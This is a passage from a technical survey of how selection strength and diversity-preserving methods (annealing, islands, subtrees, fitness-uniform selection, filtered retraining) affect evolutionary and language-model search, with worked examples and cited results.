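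With two mutants, taking one from each parent is worthwhile once α exceeds Δx. When λ is unknown, a mutant's gain is below x with probability x/(x + α). If α equals Δx, the better of one mutant from each parent is below x with probability

x/(x + α) × (x + α)/(x + 2α) = x/(x + 2α)

The average logarithm of such a score is ln 2α, the same as for two mutants of the leader. With four mutants, an even split beats using only the leader once α exceeds about 0.29Δx. A larger budget therefore justifies exploring even when prospects differ much less.

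The same pattern appeared in their simulations with more parents, where the experimenter keeps the best k variants and divides n mutants equally among them. Keeping more parents helped more when n was larger and prospects were more uneven. The result also held with normal distributions instead of exponential ones.

Further simulations covered 5, 10 and 20 rounds with 100 mutants each. Mutants inherited their parent's prospects for improvement, but with probability p these became permanently worse. Keeping more parents generally helped more over longer runs and with a higher p, because it preserved lineages that could still improve. At moderate values of p, the final winner's ancestors had ranked anywhere among the variants kept. When prospects worsened very quickly, every lineage soon ran out of improvements and variety stopped helping. Because the best number of parents to keep, k, depended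 on the number of rounds, Alpay and Desai suggest reducing k as the experiment goes on.

On a perfectly smooth landscape, keeping only the best variant is optimal. Each change has the same effect in every variant, so all variants have the same prospects for improvement and differ only in their current scores. Robertson also assumes that genes act independently, yet he recommends keeping half. The advice differs because breeding recombines genes. A useful gene variant from a low-scoring animal can end up in the same descendant as useful ones from high scorers, so discarding that animal may lose the gene variant permanently. Alpay and Desai's variants each have a single parent, and any useful change the leader lacks can still arise in its own descendants.

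A language model that rewrites one program at a time is closer to Alpay and Desai's model, but Robertson's applies better if the prompt contains several programs to combine. A tangled program tuned to the tests is harder to improve than a clean one with the same score.

Two features of the model limit how well it applies in practice. Its n counts only beneficial mutants, which may be fewer than 1% of a protein's mutants, so an experiment that screens 1,000 variants may have an n below 10. The model also assumes exact scores. When scores are noisy, the top scorer may not be the best candidate, which is a separate reason to keep several, even on a smooth landscape. Alpay and Desai note that strict selection has usually beaten lax selection in earlier experiments and simulations, which suggests that the prospects of competing proteins often don't differ much.

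### Estimating ruggedness before choosing a strategy

If the best strength depends on ruggedness, measuring ruggedness first would help. Towers, James and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence-free landscape inference for directed evolution*, propose doing this by switching selection off. A population of good variants then accumulates random mutations, and its average fitness falls towards the average of the whole landscape. The fall is slow on a smooth landscape, where neighbouring variants have similar fitness, and fast on a rugged one, where a few mutations erase most of the starting advantage.

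After an average of μ mutations, a population keeps roughly exp(−μρ) of its original advantage over the average, where ρ measures the ruggedness of the landscape. In the NK model, a standard family of artificial landscapes, the contribution of each of N positions depends on K others, and ρ is (K + 1)/N. With 45 positions, a population that starts 10 points above average is 6.4 points above it after ten mutations if K = 1, but only 0.03 points above it if K = 25.

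To choose a strategy based on ρ, Towers and colleagues simulated 49 strategies on many NK landscapes and recorded which worked best at each level of ruggedness. The strategies differed in how much they split the population and in the chance that a variant would survive regardless of its score. The standard strategy, used for comparison, kept the top 20%.

They then tested the method in simulations on four real protein landscapes, for which biologists had measured the fitness of the combinations of amino acids at three or four positions. On three of them, the chosen strategy reached 24.9%, 22.6% and 44.2% higher fitness than the standard one after 150 generations. On the fourth, the standard strategy was the best available, and the method selected it. Longer runs favoured more exploratory strategies, so the table has to match the planned number of generations.

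The measurement would probably take too many model calls for a single language-model search. The protein tests used 10,000 starting variants for three of the landscapes. A local estimate needs only three to five repeat runs, but in the NK simulations estimates were noisy for populations of 20 or fewer. Even following 20 programs through 25 rewrites each takes 500 model calls. Logs from earlier searches on similar tasks would require fewer new calls, since they contain the scores of many parents and their rewrites, although selection has already influenced which parents appear in them.

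A language model's rewrites also aren't random mutations, so a competent model may raise the average score without any selection, leaving no decay to measure. Towers and colleagues allow for biased mutations and treat the result as a description of the landscape under the mutations the search uses. That is arguably what an engineer needs, but the engineer would have to rebuild their look-up table using the model's own rewrites.

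### Switching selection off and on

Selection strength can also vary during a run. *Have you tried turning it off and on again?* (Carpenter, Feist and colleagues, 2023) argues that most laboratory evolution experiments trap their populations by applying constant pressure. The paper reviews several ways to interrupt that pressure. In a neutral round, almost everything survives, so a lineage can enter a fitness valley without dying out. A round with a related but different goal reshapes the landscape and may turn a peak into a slope. A round of negative selection favours low scorers and pushes the population off its peak in any available direction.

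Carpenter and colleagues describe an experiment by Steinberg and Ostermeier, who evolved an enzyme that protects bacteria from antibiotics. Selecting first for lower resistance and then for higher resistance increased resistance four times as much as selecting only for higher resistance. Carpenter and colleagues also describe an experiment with 4,000 yeast mutants. When either carbon or nitrogen was always scarce, a single mutant made up more than half of the final population. When the two conditions alternated, the most common mutant made up only 3%. The yeast experiment shows that alternating conditions preserves variety, but not that it produces better yeast.

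How often to switch conditions remains unclear. If selection returns too quickly, it removes the intermediates before they acquire a second change. If the useful and alternative conditions last equally long, the population gets no overall push towards the intended goal. Waiting until progress stalls is safer for an experiment that is going well, but by then the population may be harder to move off its peak.

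For a language model, one neutral round could be enough. In the earlier example, a program improves only if both its date-writing and date-reading functions change. Suppose that 1 rewrite in 10 changes only one function, that 1 in 100 changes both, and that a model given a half-changed program completes it half the time. Under strict selection, two rounds of 16 rewrites produce on average 0.3 complete versions. If all 16 rewrites survive the first round and the model rewrites each once in the second, the average is about 1.1.

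The neutral round uses up one of the few opportunities to select, and a long neutral phase would lose good programs faster than the search could copy them. Negative selection looks less promising here, because a program can get worse in many ways and few of them lead towards a better design.

### Annealing in SMCEvolve

Annealing starts with weak selection and makes it stronger as the search proceeds. Entropic particle filtering similarly flattens the weights in the first half of a run. *SMCEVOLVE* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) applies the idea to complete programs that a language model repeatedly rewrites.

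They start from a target distribution, in which each program's probability is proportional to its probability under the language model times exp(β × reward). When β is 0, this is the unselected model. They set the final β to 20, at which a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies a program's relative probability by 7.4. Few first drafts would be typical of that target, so SMCEvolve raises β from 0 in steps. Each round works as follows:

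1. The algorithm finds the largest increase in β that leaves the effective sample size at 90% of the number of programs. The weights are exp(increase × reward).
2. It redraws the parents with those weights, using systematic resampling.
3. The model rewrites each parent twice in succession. The Metropolis rule decides whether each rewrite replaces the current version, accepting a lower score with probability exp(−β × loss).

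The run ends when β reaches its target or after 15 rounds. For four programs with rewards of 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, the first increase in β would be about 2.2, which makes their chances of being picked on each draw 36%, 29%, 19% and 15%. If later programs have more similar rewards, the same rule allows a larger increase.

Jiang and colleagues' method selects parents only mildly in every round, though the effects accumulate. They describe the choice as nearly uniform early on and sharply focused later, but their rule keeps the effective sample size at 90% or above throughout. With eight programs, this means no parent can have more than a 24% chance of being picked on a draw, compared with 12.5% under a uniform choice. For normally distributed rewards in a large population, the selection intensity is about 0.32, well below the 0.56 of best-of-2.

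The acceptance rule becomes much stricter as β rises during a run. In the date example, changing one function lowers the score by 0.30. SMCEvolve would accept that change 55% of the time when β is 2, but only 0.25% of the time when β is 20. Early in a run, it can therefore accept a lower score on the way to a better version, while later it mostly improves the versions it has.

Jiang and colleagues compared SMCEvolve with three other program-evolving systems, ReEvo, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, and used the same pair of language models for all four. The table shows how many tasks SMCEvolve scored best on, based on each system's best of three runs.

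| Type of task | SMCEvolve best | Calls by SMCEvolve | Calls by the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical constructions | 9 of 10 | 128–192 | 200 |
| Speeding up numerical programs | 7 of 8 | 288–480 | 500 |
| Finding equations that fit data | 13 of 16 | 128–384 | 400 |

It also had the highest score on a task to improve a small language model's training script. On one signal-processing task, SMCEvolve made the program 19.9 times as fast, compared with 1.98 times for the best rival. But on a task to find the roots of polynomials, it made the program only 2.4 times as fast, compared with 33.9 times for ShinkaEvolve.

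These comparisons don't isolate annealing, because SMCEvolve also keeps two populations that exchange programs, learns which kinds of rewrite succeed, and shows the model other programs for inspiration. A more direct test changed only the rule for choosing parents, on the task of packing 21 circles into a rectangle. The full system scored 0.9993, always choosing the best parent scored 0.9760, and choosing at random scored 0.9514. Several quite different versions of the system finished at exactly 0.9379 or 0.9514, perhaps because they got stuck at the same few local optima. With three runs on one task, a single run that escaped such an optimum by luck could decide the ranking. The test also didn't include selection at a constant, moderate strength, which is the natural alternative to annealing.

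### What SMCEvolve's guarantee requires

Jiang and colleagues bound the number of model calls needed to approximate the target distribution. The bound grows with the product of the final β and the range of rewards, and with how long repeated rewriting takes before its output no longer depends on the starting point. The proof requires an acceptance rule that leaves the current target distribution unchanged.

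Besides the two programs' rewards, the exact rule would need the probability of the model writing each program from scratch and of its rewriting each one into the other. These probabilities aren't available for commercial language models, so SMCEvolve uses only the rewards. Jiang and colleagues reason that most rewrites are small, so the missing ratio should be close to one. It may not be when a model strongly favors rewriting in one direction. Suppose two programs are equally good and equally probable under the model, but it turns the first into the second 20% of the time and the second into the first only 1% of the time. The target distribution gives them equal shares, but the rewards-only rule would give the second a 95% share in the long run.

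The small populations also weaken the guarantee. The theory requires on the order of 100 programs to estimate averages over the target to within 0.1, but each of SMCEvolve's two populations has eight. The theorem also concerns the final population as a whole, whereas a user wants the single best program, so a skewed distribution matters little if that program is good. The argument for SMCEvolve therefore depends on its results.

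### Selecting with a few hundred model calls

SMCEvolve's settings allow up to 32 calls per round, so its mathematics runs lasted only about four to six rounds. Robertson's limit is still relevant to such short runs because small populations approach it quickly. The table applies his formula to 16 candidates per round, assuming that each candidate carries one copy of each feature instead of two and that the model can combine features from different parents. The units are the same as for the herd.

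| Kept, of 16 | 5 rounds | 12 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 5.7 |

Of these options, keeping four is best for a five-round search, but by 12 rounds keeping half is slightly better. The figures are rough because the formula assumes weak selection on each feature and no new ideas from the model. If the model does add new ideas, discarding candidates does less harm. If the model can't combine candidates, as in beam search, the reason to keep several is instead that their scores are noisy or their prospects uneven.

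The last round can usually select the most strongly, as best-of-n does. But if the score is flawed, strong selection in that round can cause over-optimisation, even if earlier rounds selected gently.

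## Keeping unlike candidates alive

Milder selection leaves more candidates in the pool, but they may all be versions of one idea. If that idea is wrong, keeping many versions of it is no safer than keeping one. Several methods therefore try to keep candidates based on different ideas, even when some of them score badly.

### Variety in wording and variety in approach

The candidates "17 × 20 + 4", "20 × 17, plus 4" and "multiply 17 by 20 and add 4" are worded differently, but all lead to 344. The opening "17 × 25 − 17" takes another approach and leads to 408, the correct answer to 17 × 24. A beam that holds only the first three candidates has variety in wording but still returns the wrong answer.

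Suppose each approach to a harder problem has a 30% chance of being right, and rewording an approach doesn't change whether it is right. Sixteen wordings of one approach then have a 30% chance of including a right answer, while four wordings each of four independent approaches have a 76% chance.

A program can easily ban identical texts, but banning duplicates can do little to preserve diversity. Sudholt (2018), in *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms*, shows this with TwoMax, which scores a string of n bits by its number of ones or its number of zeros, whichever is larger. The algorithm has to find both peaks, all ones and all zeros. Once a population reaches all zeros, it can fill up with strings that have a single one in different places. These strings are all different, but they displace the ones still approaching the other peak. For small populations, the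 expected time to find both peaks is at least of order nⁿ⁻¹, hardly better than the nⁿ without a ban.

Language models produce similar candidates. In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran beam search on GSM8K with an 8B Llama model and compared continuations of the same partial solution. Most pairs had text embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. This doesn't prove that the continuations share an approach, because two solutions to one problem share much of their vocabulary. But more similar continuations tended to give fewer distinct final answers, with an average correlation of about −0.5.

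One way to get candidates that differ in more than wording is to change the prompt. *Inference Time Alignment with Reward-Guided Tree Search* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that has the model rephrase the instruction or add detail to it, generates responses from each version, and scores every response against the original instruction. However, the method also replaces low-scoring responses with copies of the top ones at regular intervals, which can remove the variety that the new prompts created.

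### Wright's shifting balance theory

In the early 1930s, Sewall Wright proposed that a species can escape a local fitness peak if it is divided into many small populations with little migration between them. In his shifting balance theory, random genetic drift carries one population across a fitness valley, and selection then moves it up a higher peak. That population grows and sends out migrants, which bring the others to the same peak.

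In the earlier valley-crossing example, a very small population usually reached the higher peak, but extremely slowly. Running many small populations side by side gives more chances for one of them to cross early.

Biologists disagree about how much this matters in nature. Ronald Fisher, Wright's main opponent, doubted that large populations often get stuck in landscapes with many dimensions. In 1997, Jerry Coyne, Nicholas Barton and Michael Turelli argued that simpler explanations cover almost all known cases. They also saw a tension in the theory, because populations need isolation to drift across a valley but migration to spread the winners.

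Michael Wade and Charles Goodnight defended the theory. In 1991, they had tested its last step on laboratory populations of flour beetles. They moved beetles from highly productive populations into less productive ones, and productivity rose. The experiment shows that selection between populations can work when someone imposes it, but not that it is common in the wild. That limitation matters less for AI search, because an engineer can impose isolation first and migration later.

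### A lottery for low scorers, and split populations

James, Towers and colleagues (2024), in *Optimisation strategies for directed evolution without sequencing*, simulated two simple ways to keep unlike proteins. All their strategies kept 20% of the variants in each round, copied the survivors to restore the population to its original size, and mutated the copies. The standard strategy kept the top 20%. The first alternative added a "base chance", which gave every variant below a threshold the same small probability of surviving.

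If every candidate has a base chance b of surviving, the score threshold must rise to the 0.8/(1 − b) quantile to keep the total survival rate at 20%. When b is 10%, the top 11% survive automatically, and the rest each have a 10% chance, which supplies the other 9%. For normally distributed scores, this lowers the selection intensity to 0.85, from 1.40 when only the top 20% survive.

On simulated NK landscapes, the best base chance rose with ruggedness and fell as the number of positions grew. It was zero on smooth landscapes with many positions. A base chance also helped less in small populations, where each poor variant takes up a larger share of the population, and at high mutation rates, where mutation already provides exploration.

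The second alternative splits the population into groups that evolve separately, and takes the best result from any group. In one simulation, James and colleagues split 500 variants into five groups of 100. Each group still converged, with its variants differing at only 1.1% of positions by the end, but variants from different groups differed at 44% of positions on average, close to the 50% expected of unrelated strings. Splitting lowered performance when the total population was small, because each group then had too few members to search nearby variants.

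They next simulated evolution on two real landscapes, for which biologists had measured nearly all of the 160,000 possible combinations of amino acids at four positions in a protein. One landscape was for GB1, a protein that binds antibodies, and the other was for TrpB, an enzyme that makes the amino acid tryptophan. They ran each strategy 1,000 times, with a total population of 1,000 in each run.

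On GB1, the standard strategy left more than 60% of runs on a local peak 5.8 times as fit as the natural protein. Only 1% reached the highest peak, which is 9.9 times as fit. A base chance alone cut the share of runs stuck on the local peak to below 30%, and splitting alone cut it to almost zero. With both, 19% of runs reached the highest peak. On TrpB, the best combination made reaching the highest peak seven times as likely. The base chance helped more than splitting there, perhaps because TrpB has an estimated five times as many local peaks as GB1.

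The 19-fold figure is imprecise, because 1% of 1,000 runs is only about ten, and it comes from settings tuned on the same landscape. Even with those settings, 81% of runs missed the highest peak. On both proteins, the best number of groups was around 50, or 20 variants per group.

James and colleagues ranked 30 strategies on simulated landscapes ranging from smooth to rugged, to find the most reliable one for someone who knows nothing about the landscape. That strategy used up to 20 groups and no base chance. Its average rank was the 65th percentile, compared with the 42nd for the standard strategy. The base chance generally worsened results in this test, which included completely smooth landscapes.

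### Separate subtrees

Beam search can lose its variety in a single step. *Scaling test-time compute with open models*, a 2024 report from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, describes search trees that collapsed onto one step after it received a high score. The remedy was to divide the search into separate subtrees. With 16 partial solutions, ordinary beam search might keep the best four overall. The divided search runs four subtrees of four and keeps the best one in each, so a high-scoring subtree can take only one of the four places.

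In tests with a 1B Llama model and budgets of up to 256 solutions, the ordinary search did better at small budgets, while the divided search did better at large ones, mainly on easy and medium problems. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) cites a similar finding that adding subtrees worked better than widening the beam for the same budget.

Subtrees protect a candidate only from rivals in other subtrees. If the four openings for 17 × 24 are split into two pairs, the sound one loses to whichever opening it is paired with, because it scores lowest of the four. It would survive the first cut only in a subtree of its own.

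In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used subtrees for long solutions to competition problems and scored the partial solutions every 4,096 tokens. They combined the finished answers by a score-weighted vote, whereas Hugging Face had returned the highest-scoring one. With this vote, subtrees were never worse than a single tree, even at small budgets. But the comparison favours subtrees because it used the best number of them for each budget. With a 1.5B model and 256 solutions, the full method solved 45.7% of problems from four competitions and the same vote without search solved 43.2%, so search and subtrees together added 2.5 points.

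A further test used a coin flip to decide whether each subtree followed the scorer or picked its blocks at random. Accuracy fell about halfway to that of a fully random search. The unguided subtrees added variety, but not enough to make up for their lower quality.

Separate subtrees also take more computation. Texts with the same beginning can share stored computation, and *ETS* (2025) points out that separate subtrees reduce this sharing. They can also still contain many near-duplicates. Huang and colleagues' method measures how alike the possible next steps are and, where they are very alike, keeps fewer and extends each fewer times. Applied to separate subtrees on MATH-500, it cut the average number of tokens from 12,100 to 4,900. Accuracy went from 60.7% to 59.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

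### Islands that exchange candidates

Isolated groups do badly when a problem requires several right choices in a row. Sudholt describes a function that he and Jörg Lässig built to demonstrate this. It divides a string of bits into blocks, and in each block a search can collect either leading ones or leading zeros. Both raise the score equally at first, but further zeros soon add nothing, and by then switching to ones requires flipping many bits at once. The next block adds to the score only when the current one is all ones.

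An isolated group with an even chance of choosing correctly in each of ten blocks gets all ten right once in 1,024 attempts. Sixteen isolated groups include a successful one only 1.6% of the time. If the groups that pass a block send copies to those that are stuck, all 16 begin the next block from the right place. The search then fails only if all 16 choose wrongly on the same block, which happens in about 0.015% of runs. A single large population doesn't have this advantage, because drift commits all of it to one choice.

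Computer scientists call such groups islands. Lässig and Sudholt proved that islands with well-timed migration almost certainly solve this kind of problem in polynomial time, while isolated islands and a single population almost certainly need exponential time. Timing matters because migrants with zeros, the wrong choice, score as well as migrants with ones until additional zeros stop raising the score.

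Searches that use a language model to write programs have the same structure. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, gives the model programs from one island at a time and prompts it for an improved version. Every four hours, it ranks the islands by their best program, empties the bottom half, and restarts each emptied island from the best program on a surviving one. SMCEvolve, the annealed search described earlier, exchanges programs between two populations.

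Repeated restarts undo the isolation. If ten islands were equally promising, so that chance decided which survived, all ten would descend from a single original island after about eleven restarts on average. At FunSearch's rate, that would take less than two days.

### Keeping the best of each kind

A search can also define kinds of candidates explicitly and keep the best of each. MAP-Elites, an algorithm from 2015, sorts candidates into cells by features the designer chooses, such as a program's length and memory use. A new candidate competes only with the current holder of its cell, so a long program can't displace a short one.

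Clearing, one of the methods Sudholt analyses, defines a kind by distance. In its simplest form, the best candidate in a neighbourhood keeps its score and the rest get zero. Those with zero can wander through a valley, because no step lowers their score, until one is far enough away to start a new kind. On TwoMax, clearing finds both peaks efficiently, but the proof for broad neighbourhoods requires at least n²/4 candidates for strings of n bits, or 2,500 for strings of 100 bits.

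The distance measure has to suit the method. A related method, fitness sharing, divides the score among similar candidates. It finds both peaks of TwoMax with as few as three candidates if distance is the difference in the number of ones, which measures how far apart two strings are along the line between the peaks. Corus and colleagues cite experiments in which fitness sharing failed when distance was the number of differing bits.

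An easy way to sort texts into kinds is by their openings. *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a tree search that limits the number of partial solutions at each depth and can return to earlier ones while there is room. When the search finishes an answer, an optional rule deletes every remaining partial solution with the same opening to make room for others. Another option stops the search once enough finished answers agree.

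The table shows averages for Qwen3-14B on two sets of competition mathematics, one of programming and one of logic puzzles.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 38.8% | 36,400 |
| Beam search | 40.7% | 47,900 |
| Tree search | 41.7% | 20,900 |
| Tree search with deletion | 44.9% | 43,000 |
| Tree search with deletion and early stopping | 45.7% | 29,700 |

Deletion raised accuracy by 3.2 points but doubled the number of tokens. Plain tree search wasn't tested with twice the tokens, so some of the gain may come from extra searching rather than greater variety. On the programming problems, deletion used 3.6 times as many tokens and added only 0.6 points. The rule also identifies openings by their text, so after deleting everything that begins "17 × 20 + 4", the search could start again with "multiply 17 by 20 and add 4".

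### Selecting evenly across score levels

Sorting candidates into kinds is hard when nobody knows which differences matter. In *Tournament versus Fitness Uniform Selection*, Legg, Hutter and Kumar avoid the problem by using only the score to tell candidates apart. Their rule picks a random number between the lowest and highest scores in the population and chooses the candidate with the nearest score as a parent. Rare scores are therefore selected as often as common ones.

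They tested the rule on a deliberately deceptive problem. The candidates are points in a square crossed by two narrow strips, one vertical and one horizontal. A point scores 4 where the strips cross, 1 or 2 elsewhere on a strip, and 3 outside the strips. Each mutation redraws one coordinate, so a search that starts outside the strips has to accept a lower score before it can reach the crossing.

Stronger selection made this problem harder. Compared with random search, tournaments of two were slightly slower and tournaments of five were about 20 times slower. Tournaments of 15 took too long to run. A point on a strip can win a tournament only if every other entrant is also on a strip. Under the even rule, scores of 1 and 2 together supply about two thirds of the parents once both are present, however few points have them. The search time then grows as 1/w instead of 1/w², where w is the width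 of the strips. For strips that take up 1% of the square's width, the two differ by a factor of about 100.

The results on other problems were mixed. On travelling-salesman problems with random distances, tournaments of two converged too slowly and tournaments of 15 got stuck. Without any tuning, the even rule did almost as well as tournaments of five, the best setting. On one easy problem, where the task was to cover every row of a table using columns with the lowest total weight, tournaments of 15 found the optimum in four generations, while the even rule stalled far from it.

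Legg and colleagues traced some of the failures to the even rule being surprisingly greedy. In their example, 10,000 candidates score between 50 and 70 and one scores 73. The even rule picks that candidate about 8% of the time, over 50 times as often as a tournament of 15 would. Its descendants soon fill the highest levels. On logic problems where they could measure diversity, the whole population stayed diverse, but the top tenth was generally less diverse than under tournaments.

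An equal score is also poor evidence that two candidates are alike. Sudholt reports that an algorithm needs exponential time on TwoMax, which has two hills, if it never keeps two candidates with the same score. This is because offspring of candidates near the first peak keep replacing equally good candidates on the other hill.

### How many groups a budget can support

All these methods use part of the budget on candidates that look worse, and most of those candidates are worse. Corus and colleagues measured the effect on 1,000 logic problems of 100 variables each, with 100 runs per problem. Picking parents at random found the first solutions fastest. Given more time, picking the worst candidate or the loser of a small tournament solved more problems, and fully independent lineages solved the most. On a second task, choosing valuable items within several weight limits, independent lineages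 did worse than a shared population.

The best number of groups depends on how much work an approach needs before it succeeds. In the table, a system divides 64 attempts equally among several approaches, one in five of which is sound. A sound approach needs two successive improvements to succeed, and each attempt has a 10% chance of finding the next one.

| Approaches | Attempts per approach | Chance of success |
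|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 20% |
| 2 | 32 | 31% |
| 4 | 16 | 34% |
| 8 | 8 | 26% |
| 16 | 4 | 15% |

Spending all 64 attempts on one approach is too risky, and splitting them among 16 leaves too few to develop any of them. If a single improvement were enough, the best plan would be to try 64 different approaches.

Selection also works poorly in very small groups, because random drift outweighs all but large differences in fitness. Dividing 16 candidates into four groups keeps unlike approaches in different groups from displacing one another, but it leaves much of the selection within each group to chance.

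## Training a model on its own selected outputs

Filtered retraining changes the language model itself, unlike beam search, particle filtering and evolutionary search. The model generates outputs, a filter keeps the best, developers train the model on those, and the retrained model generates the next batch. An approach that drops out of the training data can then disappear from all later answers.

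The simplest method trains a model only on those of its outputs that pass a check. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found this method competitive with GRPO and PPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms. GRPO draws a group of answers to each prompt, raises the probability of those that score above the group's average, and lowers the probability of the rest.

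The loop can also arise without anyone planning it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures per request. Users pick one to enlarge, and only the enlarged pictures enter JourneyDB, a dataset that developers can use to train later models.

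### What perfect copying would do

Suppose the new model reproduced the frequencies of the selected outputs exactly. Each round would then follow the replicator equation from evolutionary biology:

new probability = old probability × fitness / mean fitness

Mean fitness rises in each round by the variance of fitness divided by mean fitness. If f is an output's fitness and f̄ is the mean, each round multiplies the output's probability by f/f̄, so the new mean is the average of f² divided by f̄. Since the average of f² equals f̄² plus the variance, the new mean exceeds f̄ by the variance divided by f̄.

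Suppose a model uses a common approach on 99% of problems and a rare approach on 1%. The common approach succeeds 40% of the time and the rare one 80%. Each round uses new problems, the filter keeps the right answers, and training changes only how often the model uses each approach. The first round raises the rare approach's share to 2.0% and the overall success rate from 40.4% to 40.8%. After seven rounds the share is 56%, and after ten it is 91%. Improvement is fastest when both approaches are common, and it slows again as selection reduces the variation, as in Robertson's herds.

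Ferbach and colleagues proved a similar result for users who choose among K outputs with probabilities proportional to exp(reward). In every round, the average of exp(reward) rises by at least (K − 1)/K times the variance of exp(reward), divided by its highest possible value. In the long run, all the probability moves to the outputs with the highest reward, which keep their original proportions relative to one another. If a model uses one of two equally good methods nine times as often as the other, training that perfectly copies the selected outputs preserves that ratio indefinitely.

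Ordinary training doesn't preserve the ratio between equally good methods. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the equation for a model that mixes several behaviours and learns by gradient ascent, the standard way of adjusting a model to raise its reward. Each behaviour's probability is set by an adjustable number, which changes at a rate equal to the probability times the difference between the behaviour's reward and the average. If two methods are equally good and better than average, but one is nine times as common, its number grows nine times as fast and the ratio widens. A variant called natural gradient ascent follows the replicator equation exactly, so it preserves the ratio.

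The variance result also assumes that fitness values stay fixed. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) shows that mean fitness can fall for a while if a type's fitness depends on which other types are common. In a retraining loop, fitness could change because people's tastes shift as they see more of a model's output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models this possibility.

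### Four mild rounds and one harsh one

Best-of-n sampling takes a lot of compute because the model generates n candidates for every answer. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi et al., 2024) trains a model to imitate its own best-of-n winners, so that a single output from the trained model is about as good as the best of n from the original. Developers can then repeat the process with the new model.

The rounds compound in the same way as repeated tournaments. With perfect copying, T rounds of best-of-n equal one round of best-of-nᵀ.

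Four rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to one round of best-of-256 but take only 16 draws per prompt. Each round moves the model only 0.64 nats from the previous model, but the four rounds together move it about 4.5 nats from where it started. A developer who compares each model only with the previous one will see four small steps, and adding them up gives 2.5 nats, which understates the total change.

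Repetition can therefore cause over-optimisation even when selection is mild in each round. In the earlier example, 1% of outputs were wrong but scored above every right answer. If a model imitated its best-of-4 winners perfectly, its average score would rise every round, but its accuracy would go from 57% after one round to 83% after two, then fall to 53% after three and 8% after four.

Mixing in data from the original source limits convergence. If half of each round's training data comes from the original distribution and the model copies the mixture exactly, every output keeps at least half of its original probability. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of exp(reward) still ends up higher than at the start with such a mixture. But the original data doesn't correct a flawed filter. In image experiments, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025)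 found that a limited amount of real data failed to protect a model when attackers had manipulated the choices.

### How an approach disappears for good

With perfect copying, an output with a fitness above zero never disappears completely. Its probability may become tiny, but it can grow again if the filter changes. With finite samples, an output can be lost by chance. An approach that the model uses 1% of the time is absent from 100 random draws about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The filter can't select a missing approach, even one that would otherwise have taken over within ten rounds.

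Riis (2026) proved in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* that retraining a text model that records only how often each word occurs is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, so a word missing from one batch never returns.

Neural networks don't copy their training data as literally as the Wright–Fisher model assumes. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) compared several networks with the model's prediction of how fast variety is lost. Two networks that generated sequences lost variety more slowly than predicted because they gave some probability to items they had never seen. An image generator lost variety faster because it concentrated on its most common kinds of picture. It went from thirty kinds to one within fifteen generations when trained only on its own output, but kept all thirty when about 10% of the training data was real.

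The training objective can also add to the loss of diversity. Sessa and colleagues note that a model trained to cover everything the target distribution produces may spread its probability too widely, while one trained to avoid outputs that are improbable under the target may concentrate on a few. They gave the two objectives equal weight, which kept the model close to the target by both measures on a summarisation task.

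Gilestro's model implies that the number of real samples added per generation matters more than their share. Adding ten real samples per generation keeps about 95% of the original diversity, however many generated samples accompany them. Diversity here means the chance that two random outputs are of different types, so it mostly reflects the common types. Preserving rare types takes far more real samples. A type that occurs once in 10,000 outputs has only a 63% chance of appearing among 10,000 real samples.

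### Fewer problems solved in many attempts

Researchers measure the range of problems a model can solve with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 95% on the first and lowers it to zero on the second. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 47.5%, while pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

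Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the originals overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32B model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts before training than after it. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell steadily.

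Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The original model had 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution used sound reasoning.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, trace part of the loss to the number of answers GRPO draws per problem. If all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from them. If they are mixed, it learns from the right answers in the group, and any right approach the group happens to miss can lose probability. Let μ be the chance that an answer is right and τ the chance that it is right and uses a particular rare approach. The chance that a group of N is mixed but misses that approach is

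(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

If half of a model's answers are correct (μ = 50%) and 1% use a rare correct approach (τ = 1%), the chance that a group of answers causes an update without containing the rare approach is 49% for two answers, 92% for eight, 72% for 32 and 8% for 256. Medium-sized groups have the highest chance because they nearly always cause an update but seldom contain the rare approach.

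Their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. The last column covers tasks unlike the mathematics problems used in training.

| Training | Mathematics, pass@1 | Mathematics, pass@256 | Other tasks, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 70.5 | 70.7 |
| Groups of 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 67.3 |
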